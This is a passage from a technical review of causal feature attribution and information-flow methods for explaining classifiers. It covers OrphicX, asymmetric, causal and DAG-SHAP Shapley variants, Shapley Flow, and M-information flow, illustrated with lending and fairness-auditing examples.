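The flow from the causal factors therefore no longer equals mutual information. Lin and colleagues calculate the flow with the back-door adjustment, averaging over the attributes as they occur in the whole data set. Each estimate combines 25 draws of the causal factors, 5 sets of attributes, 100 draws of the other factors and 2 generated sets of edges, for a total of 25,000 combinations.

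Besides the flow, the objective contains three terms, which reward realistic edges, small explanations, and explanations that give nearly the same output as the complete input. Lin and colleagues measured how often the classifier gave the selected part alone the same label as the complete input. They compared OrphicX with three other explanation methods on two synthetic data sets with planted patterns (BA-shapes and Tree-cycles) and two sets of about 4,000 molecules each (MUTAG and NCI1).

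| Data and size of explanation | OrphicX | Gem | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-shapes, 5 edges | 82.4% | 64.7% | 67.6% | 59.5% |
| Tree-cycles, 6 edges | 85.7% | 74.3% | 20.0% | 76.2% |
| MUTAG, 70% of edges | 77.2% | 71.4% | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| NCI1, 70% of edges | 77.1% | 70.6% | 68.6% | 65.2% |

The advantage is clear, but it is uncertain how much of it comes from the flow, since the last term of the objective directly trains for the agreement that this test measures. Lin and colleagues also ran a more specific test on MUTAG, in which they added noise with a standard deviation of 1.3 to the factors. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 82.6% when they added the noise to the 3 causal factors, but only to 92.6% when they added it to the other 13. Without the flow term, influence was spread across all the factors, so the term does concentrate influence in a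 few of them.

Lin and colleagues also trained OrphicX on molecules with one range of attributes, tested it on molecules with another, and concluded that it is robust to this shift. The results on MUTAG hardly support this conclusion, because agreement fell from 77.2% to 67.1% with 70% of the edges, although it fell by less than 2 points with 90%.

The back-door adjustment also has a drawback. It combines one molecule's edges with attributes from other molecules, which can produce chemically impossible molecules, such as one containing a hydrogen atom with four bonds. The classifier will return an output for these combinations, but O'Shaughnessy and colleagues introduced a generator to avoid unrealistic inputs.

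### Whether the method needs causal knowledge

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues say that their method does not require knowledge of causal structure, which is true in the sense that the user supplies no graph of the real-world features. The method does not discover such a graph either. It uses the same graph for every data set, and the arrows are correct because they describe the generator and the classifier.

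SCORE shows what this leaves out. Suppose a lender approves an application when S = X + Z is positive. The following generator reproduces the joint distribution of X and Z exactly:

X = 0.95α + 0.32β and Z = 0.95α − 0.32β

Then S = 1.90α, so α alone determines the decision. The flow from α is 1 bit, the maximum, and the flow from β is zero. This generator is optimal whether Z causes X, X causes Z or a hidden common cause acts on both, because the data and the lender's model are the same in all three cases. But raising Z by 1 in the world raises S by 1.8 in the first case and by 1 in the other two. The explanation correctly describes how decisions vary across applicants, but an applicant cannot use it to work out what to change.

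Gianluca Carloni's doctoral thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes causal explanations as accounting for the causal structure of either the model's mechanics or the process that generates the data. Learned factors give a causal explanation of the model's mechanics, even though a generator that imitates the data is easy to mistake for a causal model of the world.

A generator that is faithful to the data can even hide what the classifier uses. Tran and colleagues note that sky often appears in pictures of planes without necessarily causing the prediction "plane". If sky and planes always appeared together in the data, a faithful generator could only vary them together. A classifier that detects planes and one that detects sky could then have the same causal factor and the same information flow.

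*OCCAM* (2026) could separate the two by removing one concept at a time from the image itself and recording how the class scores change. This requires neither a learned generator of this kind nor the classifier's gradients. However, an image with the sky removed may look unlike anything in the data, so part of the change in scores may be a response to the editing. Choosing between the generator and this approach is the same as choosing between observational and interventional Shapley values, and an auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on the background needs the intervention.

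### Whether data alone can identify the factors

More than one set of independent factors can reproduce the data perfectly. In SCORE, α and β are one such set, Z and the noise in X are another, and any rotation of either pair also works. Tran and colleagues cite a general result by Locatello and colleagues from 2019 that unsupervised learning cannot separate the underlying factors without further assumptions about the model or the data.

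The flow term helps to choose among these possibilities, but the choice depends on the classifier. If the lender's model used only Z, the causal factor would be Z. The flow term does not determine how influence is divided within α. For the linear classifier above, a generator with two causal factors could have one parallel to a, with a flow of 0.28 bits, and one perpendicular to it, with zero flow. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees would give each a flow of 0.13 bits. The joint flow and the fit to the data would not change, so the objective as written would have the same value for both pairs. The joint flow of 1.49 bits in the Fashion-MNIST experiment is therefore easier to interpret than the flow from either causal factor alone.

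In practice, VAEs often find separate, recognisable factors. To explain this, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) points to orthogonality, a property that the usual VAE encoder implicitly favours, in which different factors change the data in perpendicular directions. The paper considers the usual explanation, that the factors are independent, incomplete. Standard normalizing flows also start from independent noise, but they do not separate the factors. The paper concludes that neither statistical independence nor causal direction defines a latent factor.

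Orthogonality would make the factors in SCORE unique, apart from their order and signs. It selects α and β because one moves X and Z together and the other moves them apart by equal amounts. It would select the same factors even if Z actually caused X, so an assumption can be strong enough to identify the factors without identifying causes.

Researchers in causal representation learning attempt the harder task of recovering both the latent factors and the dependences between them when neither is known, as *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) defines the problem. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had already identified this as the main obstacle to dropping their assumption that the factors are independent, because their method of estimating information flow would also work for dependent factors. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026), which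 separates what two classes of images share from what distinguishes them, acknowledges that its factors are not identifiable without strong assumptions and do not reveal causal structure. It describes this as generally impossible with purely observational data of a single type, and suggests using prior knowledge or repeated measurements over time.

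## Dividing a single prediction along the arrows of a feature graph

The measures so far describe how a model behaves across a whole population, but a rejected loan applicant usually wants to know why the model gave their application a below-average score. Several methods answer this by dividing the difference between one prediction and a baseline among the features, or among the arrows of the features' causal graph. The shares are in the units of the output, such as points of a credit score, rather than in bits.

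These shares can be negative, so they show whether a feature raised or lowered the score. Unlike information flows, they also add up to the full distance. But the methods measure only changes in the mean output. Suppose a model returns F·G, where G has mean 0 and F is an independent feature that equals 1 or 3. Setting F to 3 instead of 1 triples the spread of the output. Information flow detects this change, but the expected output is 0 either way. F therefore gets credit only in orders where G is set first. If G is unmeasured noise in a real-world outcome rather than an input, F gets no credit.

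In SCORE, an applicant with x = z = 1 gets a score of 2, while the average score is 0, so there are 2 points to divide. The observational and interventional Shapley values both give each feature 1 point. The methods below use the arrow Z → X and divide the points differently.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the observational version of v(T), the model's expected output given the values in T, but they average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects:

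φᵢ = Σ w(π) [v(i and all features before i in π) − v(all features before i in π)]

The sum runs over all orders π. The weight w(π) is the same for every permitted order and zero for the others.

SCORE has only one permitted order, Z then X. Observing Z = 1 raises the expected score from 0 to 1.8, because X then has a mean of 0.8. Learning that X is 1 adds the remaining 0.2. Z therefore gets 1.8 points and X gets 0.2.

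Ordinary Shapley values are the only division that satisfies four axioms. This method drops one of them, symmetry, which requires equal credit for two features that add the same amount to every group they join. Frye and colleagues object that symmetry forces an even split between a feature and its exact consequence, such as annual and monthly salary, when one might want to credit only the cause. The other three axioms still hold: the shares sum to the total, a feature that never changes v gets nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sums of the shares.

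The method does not need a complete graph. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Their only causal assumption was that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features. They averaged the values over the data set, which divides up the model's accuracy instead of a single prediction. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, at roughly 3% of the accuracy. That is a large amount because the network's 85% accuracy was only nine percentage points higher than the 76% from always predicting the lower income.

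Frye and colleagues attribute the result to sex's influence on later features such as marital status, occupation and working hours. But the method conditions on observed values, so it also credits sex with any association that has another source, such as how people entered the survey.

The permitted orders can also put effects before causes. In SCORE, this gives X 1.8 points and Z 0.2. Frye and colleagues use a variant of this reversed order to test for discrimination, by measuring how much a sensitive attribute such as gender still matters once certain legitimate features have their values.

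### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all orders and change v instead:

v(T) = E[output | do(the features in T take their actual values)]

The change takes place in the world, so the effects of the features in T respond to it. The interventional version changes only the model's input.

In SCORE, setting Z to 1 gives an expected score of 1.8. Setting X to 1 gives 1, because Z does not respond. Z adds 1.8 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its causal Shapley value is the average, 1.4. X adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is 0.6.

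Heskes and colleagues also split each value into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the expected output when the feature takes its actual value but the distribution of the other features stays the same. The indirect part comes from the resulting change in that distribution. For Z, the direct part is 1.0 and the indirect part is 0.4. The indirect part is only half of Z's full influence through X, which is 0.8, because in half of the orders X already has its value when Z is added, so Z cannot change it.

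Jung and colleagues introduced do-Shapley values in 2022. These values use the same formula as causal Shapley values, and many researchers treat the two names as equivalent. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by target, with causal Shapley values explaining a model's output and do-Shapley values explaining the real-world outcome.

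Heskes and colleagues describe a model that predicts bicycle rentals mainly from temperature. A temperature of 13 degrees is cold for autumn and warm for winter, but a method that ignores the arrow from season to temperature gives the same explanation for an autumn day and a winter day at 13 degrees. Asymmetric and causal values both reflect the difference between the two days. Asymmetric values give the season full credit for the temperature expected in that season, and causal values give it half. Heskes and colleagues say the choice between them depends on context, since some theories hold that people judge causes by sampling several scenarios and others that people mostly blame the root cause.

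They object to the asymmetric version because adding an arrow of zero strength can change its values. Suppose a model returns the XOR of two independent fair coins. When the output is 1, it is 0.5 above average, and each coin gets 0.25. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first coin to the second changes no probability, but the asymmetric version then gives the first coin 0 and the second 0.5. Causal Shapley values stay at 0.25 each. This is a serious problem in practice, because no data can show whether an arrow of zero strength belongs in the graph.

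Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021) point out in *Shapley Flow* that causal Shapley values have the opposite weakness. A feature loses credit merely because the graph includes variables downstream of it. For example, adding to SCORE a variable W that copies Z perfectly and passes the value on to X changes neither the model nor the data on X and Z. Yet the causal Shapley value of Z falls from 1.4 to 1.27 and that of X from 0.6 to 0.47, while W receives 0.27. The asymmetric values of Z and X remain 1.8 and 0.2.

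### Shapley Flow

Wang and colleagues avoid this competition between causes and effects by giving credit to arrows instead of features. They compare the case being explained with a background case and treat each arrow as a channel that carries its source's value to its target. All channels start with background values. An arrow's credit is the change in the output when its channel switches to its source's current value, averaged over the orders in which the channels can switch.

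The average is necessary because inputs can interact. If a model returns "A or B" and both inputs change from 0 to 1, switching only one channel back would leave the output at 1, so neither channel would receive any credit.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a random order for the arrows that leave each node.
2. Start at a source and follow one arrow at a time towards the output, updating each node on the way.
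3. When the update reaches the output, credit the change to every arrow on the path just travelled.
4. Continue until all paths have carried their update, then repeat with other orders and average.

Each update reaches the output before the next one starts.

For SCORE, the graph needs a noise node for the part of X that does not come from Z. The applicant has x = 1 and z = 1, so the noise is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With a background of zeros, the path Z → output gets 1.0 points, the path Z → X → output gets 0.8, and the path from the noise through X gets 0.2. The arrow from X to the output lies on the last two paths, so it gets 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0.

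An explanation boundary is a cut that separates the sources from the output. Everything on the output's side counts as the model, and the arrows that cross the cut are its inputs. SCORE has two:

- If only the output lies beyond the cut, the crossing arrows are Z → output with 1.0 and X → output with 1.0. These are the interventional Shapley values.
- If X also lies beyond it, the crossing arrows are Z → output with 1.0, Z → X with 0.8 and noise → X with 0.2. Adding up the credit by source gives Z 1.8 and the noise 0.2, which matches the asymmetric values.

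Wang and colleagues see the dispute over observational and interventional explanations as partly a disagreement about where to draw this boundary. In Shapley Flow, the credits of the arrows crossing any boundary must sum to the difference between the two predictions, and an arrow that crosses two boundaries must get the same credit in both. These axioms, together with linearity and zero credit for arrows that never change the output, allow only one way to assign the credits.

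"Shapley Flow: A Graph-based Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" tests the method on a health survey of 9,932 people with 18 measurements each. The researchers drew the causal graph themselves and describe it as an oversimplification. For a linear model of survival, they compared each method's credits with the true direct and indirect effects on 1,000 test cases. Shapley Flow had no error. Interventional Shapley values had no error for direct effects but a mean error of 0.8 for indirect ones, and asymmetric values had mean errors of 1.5 for direct effects and 0.6 for indirect ones. This confirms that the program works, but the result was almost inevitable, because a method that gives each feature only one number cannot match both its direct and indirect effects when they differ.

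In their more informative non-linear example, the explained person was older than the background person, and risk rises with age in the data. The interventional and asymmetric values for age were 0.10 and 0.16, but the observational value was −0.26, as if being older lowered risk. It was negative because the person's serum magnesium level suggested someone even older, so in orders where magnesium came first, learning the actual age lowered the predicted risk.

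The drawback of Shapley Flow's detail is that its results depend on the equations of the features, not just on their probabilities. In PARITY, when x = 1 and z = 0, the output is 1 and its average is 0.1, so the method divides 0.9. If copying errors flip X, Shapley Flow with randomly drawn background cases assigns 0 to Z and 0.9 to the noise. If errors instead make X stick at a value, it assigns 0.25 to Z and 0.65 to the noise. The intrinsic causal contribution has the same drawback.

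### Splitting credit from the top down

Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, also credit arrows, but they start from the whole change in the output and pass it down the graph. In their example, the output is

Y = X₁ + X₃ + 2X₄ + 2X₅, with X₃ = 5X₁, X₄ = X₂ and X₅ = X₂

When X₁ and X₂ both change from 0 to 1, Y rises from 0 to 10. The method places a dummy node above the two sources and assigns it all 10 points. It then divides the points between the sources with the Shapley value, by calculating how large the effect would have been if one source had not changed. X₁ gets 6 and X₂ gets 4. The method next divides the 6 points of X₁ among its outgoing arrows by calculating how much X₁ would have received if one arrow had not passed the change on. The direct arrow gets 1 and the arrow to X₃ gets 5. The two arrows from X₂ get 2 each.

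The result is the only division that satisfies four axioms: the credit entering a node equals the credit leaving it, redundant arrows get no credit, equivalent arrows get equal credit, and the division is linear. In SCORE, with X's noise as a second source, this recursive Shapley value gives the same credits as Shapley Flow.

Singal and colleagues left open how to compute the values efficiently for non-linear systems and how to extend them to graphs with random mechanisms. A longer paper, *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* (Singal and Michailidis, 2024), again starts from changes in the source variables and compares flow-based division with other ways of quantifying an effect, including direct and indirect effects.

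### DAG-SHAP and its objections to earlier methods

Sun and colleagues propose DAG-SHAP, which intervenes on arrows without needing noise nodes. An intervention on the arrow Z → X passes the actual value of Z to X, while the other arrows from Z continue to carry a random value. Pearl's definition of the indirect effect similarly gives a cause different values along different paths. An arrow's credit is the average change in the expected output from adding the arrow to the intervention, taken over all orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's credit is the sum of the credits of its outgoing arrows.

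SCORE has three such orders, and the result is the same in each: 1.0 for Z → output, 0.8 for Z → X and 0.2 for X → output. Z therefore gets 1.8 and X gets 0.2. The methods differ more in PARITY, again for x = 1 and z = 0:

| Method | Z in SCORE | X in SCORE | Z in PARITY | X in PARITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.90 |
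| Causal Shapley | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Shapley Flow (Z and X's noise) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 or 0.25 | 0.90 or 0.65 |
| DAG-SHAP | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Sun and colleagues object to causal Shapley values because X receives credit for influence that it inherited from Z. In SCORE, 0.4 of X's 0.6 points are for inherited influence. They object to asymmetric values because a cause can never gain from cooperating with its effects. In PARITY, for example, Z always comes first and gets nothing, although the output of 1 depends on Z being 0 as much as on X being 1.

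Their case against Shapley Flow is weaker. They object that the credits of all features do not sum to the total. In SCORE, the outgoing arrows of Z, X and the noise get 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2 points, which sum to 3. But Wang and colleagues intend the credits to add up only across a boundary, and there they do. They also object that Shapley Flow ignores what a feature contributes independently of its causes. That is true only if the graph has no noise nodes, and Wang and colleagues added one to every feature in their health example. DAG-SHAP's real advantage is that it needs only the probability of each feature given its parents, so it gives the same answer whether errors in PARITY flip X or make it stick.

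One of Sun and colleagues' examples also contains a mistake. X₁ and a noise term are uniform between 0 and 1, X₂ is their sum, and the output is the larger of X₁ and X₂. For the input (1, 2), they report 1.5 points for X₁ and 0.5 for X₂, and argue that X₁ deserves more. But they start from a baseline of zero and then let the noise take its average value of 0.5 when they set X₁, so X₁ gets the credit for both changes. DAG-SHAP gives each feature 1 point if the baseline is zero throughout, and 0.5 if the baseline is the average output. The objection to causal Shapley values still holds, since they give X₂ three quarters of the total under either baseline.

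For their experiments, Sun and colleagues needed a correct answer to compare with. They replaced each cause that had several outgoing arrows with one copy per arrow, computed asymmetric causal Shapley values for the copies, and added them up. They did this for a synthetic data set with four features, for census income data, and for Griliches76, a data set on the US labour market. The mean absolute errors for neural networks were:

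| Data | DAG-SHAP | Interventional | Observational | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 6.84 | 19.80 | 31.02 | 58.75 | 78.92 |
| Census | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Griliches76 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 2.44 | 0.52 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP also had the lowest errors with boosted decision trees on all three data sets. However, intervening on a copy that has only one outgoing arrow is the same as intervening on that arrow, so the benchmark is in effect DAG-SHAP computed another way. The errors therefore show that the methods give substantially different results on real data, and that the two ways of computing DAG-SHAP match apart from sampling and fitting errors, but not that its division is the right one. Sun and colleagues also left Shapley Flow and the recursive method out of the comparison.

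### How many interventions to evaluate

Computing causal Shapley values requires the expected output under an intervention on each group of features, and d features form 2ᵈ groups. Jung and colleagues derived a separate formula for each group that expresses this expected output in terms of observed probabilities, and then had to estimate each one. In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), Parafita, Garriga and colleagues consider this approach unworkable for complex graphs.

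They instead fit a single causal model that follows the assumed graph and reproduces the data, with one equation and one noise term per variable. Simulating an intervention in this model gives v for any group. The fitted equations may differ from the true ones, but if the graph and the data together determine the result of an intervention, every model that follows the graph and fits the data perfectly gives the same result. For example, the flipping and sticking versions of PARITY have the same causal Shapley values.

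In 30 simulated data sets, models that fitted the data better produced more accurate values, and a linear model did worst. Parafita and colleagues also extend the method to individual real-world outcomes. If nothing hidden affects both the outcome and the features, and the outcome is a function of its parents plus noise, the method attributes the gap between the actual and expected outcomes to the noise.

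Many groups are redundant, because setting a feature has no effect if other features in the group block all its paths to the output. In the version of SCORE with the relay W, setting W and X together has the same effect as setting X alone. Parafita and colleagues remove these features from each group and store the result, so they evaluate each irreducible set only once. That version of SCORE has eight groups but only six irreducible sets.

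In random graphs with up to 20 features, where each possible arrow was present with probability 0.1, about 90% of the groups became redundant as the number of features grew. In another test, with an arrow probability of 0.25, the method was about ten times as fast as evaluating every group and twice as fast as storing results without reducing the groups. The gain was smaller for one system with 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders, where the time fell from 26 minutes to just over 21.

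In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) rewrite the Shapley value as a weighted sum over only the irreducible sets. To find these sets, their algorithm starts with the set of all features and repeatedly removes a feature that still has an unblocked path to the output. Computing the exact value takes time proportional to the number of irreducible sets, which ranges from about d for a chain of d features to 2ᵈ.

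If there are too many irreducible sets for the budget, the algorithm evaluates as many different ones as it can and estimates the rest. On tabular data sets from the TALENT collection, the error fell to rounding error once the budget covered all irreducible sets. Two leading general-purpose estimators still had errors with twice that budget. Across 156 of these data sets, the number of irreducible sets was often well below 2ᵈ. Witter and colleagues learned the causal graphs from the data and treated them as correct, so the experiment tests the computation but not the explanations.

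None of these savings apply when every feature is a direct input to the model, because no feature can then block another's path. This is the case in Original SCORE, where all four groups are irreducible. Parafita and colleagues reply that feeding every available feature to a model is bad practice, since some add nothing once the others are known. This is good advice for designing a model, but it does not help an auditor who has to explain an existing one.

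### What each method must know about the features

The methods with finer divisions generally need more causal knowledge:

| Method | Required knowledge |
|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley | A partial causal order and the joint distribution of the features |
| Causal Shapley, as implemented by Heskes and colleagues | The same, plus whether a hidden common cause acts within each group of unordered features |
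| Do-Shapley | The complete graph, including the position of any hidden common causes |
| DAG-SHAP | The complete graph and the distribution of each feature given its parents |
| Shapley Flow and recursive Shapley | The complete graph and an equation for every feature, including its noise |

The software package *shapr* (2025) implements the asymmetric and causal versions for partial orders. The user sorts the features into groups and orders the groups, but not the features within them. For causal Shapley values, the user must also state which groups are confounded, because setting one of two correlated features in a group changes the other if they influence each other, but not if a hidden common cause explains the correlation.

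Do-Shapley values can be computed despite hidden common causes, as long as the graph and the data still determine the effect of each intervention. Witter and colleagues prove that checking the d interventions on single features is enough, so a user can find out whether the values are computable before fitting any model.

Wang and colleagues consider having to specify a complete graph less of a drawback than it seems, because methods that don't use one also make causal assumptions. For instance, interventional Shapley values correspond to a graph in which no feature affects another.

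## Tracking a message through a known computation without intervening

The causal graph of a model's features is usually an assumption, but anyone with access to a neural network can inspect its internal connections. Inspecting them does not show what information each one carries. Suppose a lender's network receives applicants' occupation and working hours, which partly reveal their sex, but not sex itself. An auditor may want to know which connections carry information about sex, and whether cutting them would make the decisions depend less on sex.

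Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, look for such connections using only recordings of what passes along each one. Their main interest was the brain, where recording is easier than intervening. For example, they ask whether information about a tool that someone sees reaches the motor cortex before or after the area that recognises objects. The variable they want to follow is called the message, M, which for the auditor is the applicant's sex. Transfer entropy has no message, so it can show that one site helps to predict another, but not what the information is about.

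### Why testing each connection alone fails

The simplest test for whether a connection carries the message M is whether its signal has positive mutual information with M. Venkatesh and colleagues use an XOR to show that this test can miss the message. Suppose M and Z are independent fair bits, and one connection carries M XOR Z while another carries Z. As with an encrypted text and its key, neither signal alone gives any information about M, but a node that receives both can XOR them to recover M exactly. The test would miss the message on both connections, then detect it again in the node's output.

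PARITY has the same structure if M is the copying error, which the output equals but neither input reveals alone.

The remedy is to test a connection given the signals on other connections at the same time. Conditioning on one other connection fails if two coins mask the message, and conditioning on all the others fails if every signal has a duplicate. The table shows how many bits about M a connection can provide in each case:

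| Signals on the connections | Alone | Given one other | Given all others | Given the best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M XOR Z, Z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M XOR Z₁ XOR Z₂, Z₁, Z₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M XOR Z (twice), Z (twice) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Venkatesh and colleagues therefore allow any set. A connection E has M-information flow if

I(M; E | S) > 0 for some set S of other connections at the same time

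where E and S stand for the signals and S may be empty. In PARITY, each input provides 0.469 bits about the copying error once the other is known, so both connections have M-information flow. Unlike Ay and Polani's information flow, this definition uses only observed probabilities.

### A path from input to output

Venkatesh and colleagues prove that if the signals leaving a node depend on M, then an unbroken path of connections with M-information flow leads to that node from the inputs. The theorem has three conditions:

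- Signals move in discrete steps. A connection that skips a layer of a network counts as part of every layer it passes.
- Each node computes its signals from what it receives and, possibly, from random noise of its own that is independent of M and of all earlier signals.
- M enters the system only at the start.

The theorem can be proved one step at a time. A node is "reached" if a path with flow leads to it from the inputs. Connections from reached nodes to unreached ones have no flow, so their signals add no information about M, whatever other signals from the same step are known. The earliest unreached nodes receive signals only over such connections, so what they send is independent of M. One step later, unreached nodes receive signals only from those nodes and over other connections without flow, so what they send is also independent of M. The same argument applies at every later step,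 so no unreached node can send signals that depend on M.

A trained feedforward network usually meets the second condition because its nodes add no noise. But its input features may be correlated, so an analyst has to treat every feature as a possible start of the path. In PARITY, no feature individually depends on the copying error, so requiring that dependence would rule out every starting point.

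Finding the path from data also requires error-free recordings of every connection. If the signal Z passes through an unobserved node, M XOR Z looks like pure noise and the path breaks. An analyst can detect a hidden node if the observed signals at one step give information about M that was missing one step earlier. This check fails if the hidden node's signal duplicates information that the observed connections together carry.

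Once the analyst knows which connections have flow, a simple search backwards from the output finds all the paths. Testing the connections takes most of the computation. In a layer with 20 connections, each one has 524,288 possible sets S, and every additional connection doubles that number.

### The limits of observation

Under this definition, the connection that carries Z in the XOR example has M-information flow even though Z was never computed from M. If a separate node generates Z by tossing a coin, M-information flow leaves that node although none enters it. Venkatesh and colleagues call such nodes orphans.

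In a second paper, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, in *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?*, compare this with counterfactual causal influence. M influences a connection in this sense if changing M alone, with the outcome of every random draw held fixed, can change the signal. M XOR Z passes this test and Z does not. The criterion also guarantees a path from the inputs and leaves no orphans. But they prove that no observational measure that guarantees such paths can match it in every case. The counterexample works as follows:

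1. A node receives a fair bit M and tosses a fair coin Z. It sends M XOR Z to an upper relay and Z to a lower relay.
2. Both relays pass their signals on unchanged to a final node, which XORs them and recovers M.
3. If M changes while the coin stays the same, both signals on the upper path change and both on the lower path stay the same. M therefore influences only the upper path.
4. An observer sees the joint distribution of M and the four signals. When M is 0, all four signals are 0 or all four are 1, with equal probability. When M is 1, the upper pair is 1 and the lower pair is 0, or the reverse, again with equal probability.
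5. Swapping the upper and lower pairs leaves this distribution unchanged, so an observational measure must treat both paths alike.
6. The measure guarantees at least one path with flow, so it must assign flow to both, including the lower path, which M does not influence.

The final node still needs the lower path, because it could not recover M without Z. The theorem concerns whether the message affects a connection, not whether that connection affects the output.

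Setting M while leaving the coin random would not help, because the distributions of the signals would be as symmetric as before. One has to hold the coin fixed or read the rule the first node uses to compute its signals. Both are easy in a neural network if M is an input. But if M is the applicant's sex and the network receives only occupation and working hours, the auditor must also know how those features would have differed for the same person with a different sex. That requires a causal model of the features, which observational tracking was meant to make unnecessary.

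Removing orphans does not fully solve the problem either. In another example, one connection carries M XOR Z while a second carries both M and Z to a relay, which drops M and passes on Z. At the first step, the connection carrying M XOR Z has no flow, because M XOR Z on its own is independent of M and adds nothing once M and Z are known. The backward search therefore discards that connection and keeps the one carrying Z. Venkatesh and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice. They suggest conditioning on functions of the other signals, such as just Z from the pair, but there is no general way to search all possible functions.

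Counterfactual influence can also be present on a connection that gives later nodes no information about M. This happens when the connection carries M XOR Z and no other trace of Z remains in the system. M influences the connection, but no later node can recover anything about M from it.

### Does the flow predict the effect of pruning?

An auditor may care less about an exact match than about whether the flow points to the right connections to cut. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) points out that it can fail to do so in both directions. A neuron can carry a lot of information about M that later layers ignore, and a neuron without flow can act as a gate. Suppose M is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and W is independently 0 or −2 with equal probability. A neuron receives both and returns M + W if the sum is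 positive and 0 otherwise. Its output has 0.31 bits of information about M. Cutting the connection from W, which has no flow about M, raises this to 1 bit.

To test the measure in practice, they trained small networks on biased data and measured two flows, one about the true label and one about a protected attribute such as sex. They defined the amount of flow at a neuron V as the largest value of I(M; V | S) over all sets S of neurons in the same layer. For a connection, they multiplied this amount by the absolute value of its weight, which they describe as a heuristic.

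They estimated most of these quantities by training classifiers to predict M from the neurons' activations. If M is a fair bit and a classifier is right 90% of the time, the activations contain at least 0.531 bits about M. But the estimate of conditional mutual information is the difference between two such lower bounds, so it can be too high or too low.

The experiment used three kinds of data, with 100 networks for each combination of data and architecture:

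- Synthetic data with three features, two of which were informative about the label only for one of the two protected groups.
- A sample of 10,600 people from the Adult census data, selected so that two thirds of the men and one third of the women had high incomes. The protected attribute was sex.
- Images from MNIST. The networks separated 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s, and the protected attribute was whether the digit was even or odd.

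Venkatesh and colleagues first removed one connection at a time and measured the change in the network's accuracy and in its bias, meaning how well its output reveals the protected attribute. The table shows the correlation between a connection's flow and the drop caused by removing it, layer by layer from input to output. The MNIST figures exclude the connections from the pixels.

| Network | Label flow and drop in accuracy | Protected-attribute flow and drop in bias |
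|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 1 hidden layer | 0.35, 0.20 | 0.47, 0.03 |
| Adult, 1 hidden layer | 0.77, 0.11 | 0.52, 0.18 |
| Adult, 2 hidden layers | 0.57, 0.51, 0.04 | 0.62, 0.48, 0.10 |
| MNIST, 5 hidden layers | 0.12, 0.19, 0.11, 0.02, −0.03 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.04, −0.03, −0.12 |

The flow was useful in the early layers of the small networks and nearly useless in the last layer. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the last layer's results to redundancy, because two output neurons encode the same decision and cutting one connection affects only one of them. They suggest that the correlations were low for MNIST because single connections matter little in such a large network, but its hidden layers have only six neurons each. They also switched to a faster estimator for MNIST that assumes Gaussian variables, so size may not be the only reason.

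Even the higher correlations are hard to interpret, because the flow of a connection includes its weight. Removing a connection with a large weight tends to change the output regardless of what information it carries.

A second test provides better evidence. Venkatesh and colleagues ranked neurons, connections and whole paths by the ratio of protected-attribute flow to label flow, then gradually reduced the weights of those at the top. On the synthetic data, this lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. Reversing the ratio lowered accuracy and increased bias. In a check on the smaller Adult network, random pruning gave results between those of the two rankings. On the Adult data, pruning whole neurons worked better than pruning single connections, even though the ranking of neurons does not use the weights, so the flow itself seems to help identify what to prune.

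The two flows cannot be fully separated in the Adult data because sex and income are correlated. Even if a network predicted income perfectly, someone could use its output to guess a person's sex correctly two thirds of the time, so some connections must carry information about both. Venkatesh and colleagues do not consider their tests rigorous enough to justify using the method to make real systems fair.

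### Larger networks

The number of sets S makes the exact measure impractical for large networks, so researchers have turned to simpler related measures. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks units in four open-source language models by their synergy relative to their redundancy. Synergy is information that two units provide only together, and redundancy is information that either provides alone. In three of the models, the units are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. In the fourth, they are expert modules, only some of which the model uses for each token.

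The ranking uses only observations, but the paper also tests it by intervening. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads reduced performance on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, much more than adding noise to random heads. Disturbing the most redundant heads reduced performance the least. This agrees with the 2021 result that observational measures can help choose targets for intervention, and extends it to much larger networks. But the measure does not follow a chosen message, so an auditor could not use it to find which heads carry information about sex.

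It also considers only pairs of units, because a full decomposition over all units is intractable, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes. Analyzing only pairs can miss a message masked by two coin flips, which can be recovered only from all three signals together.

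## One data set, several causal graphs: how each measure changes

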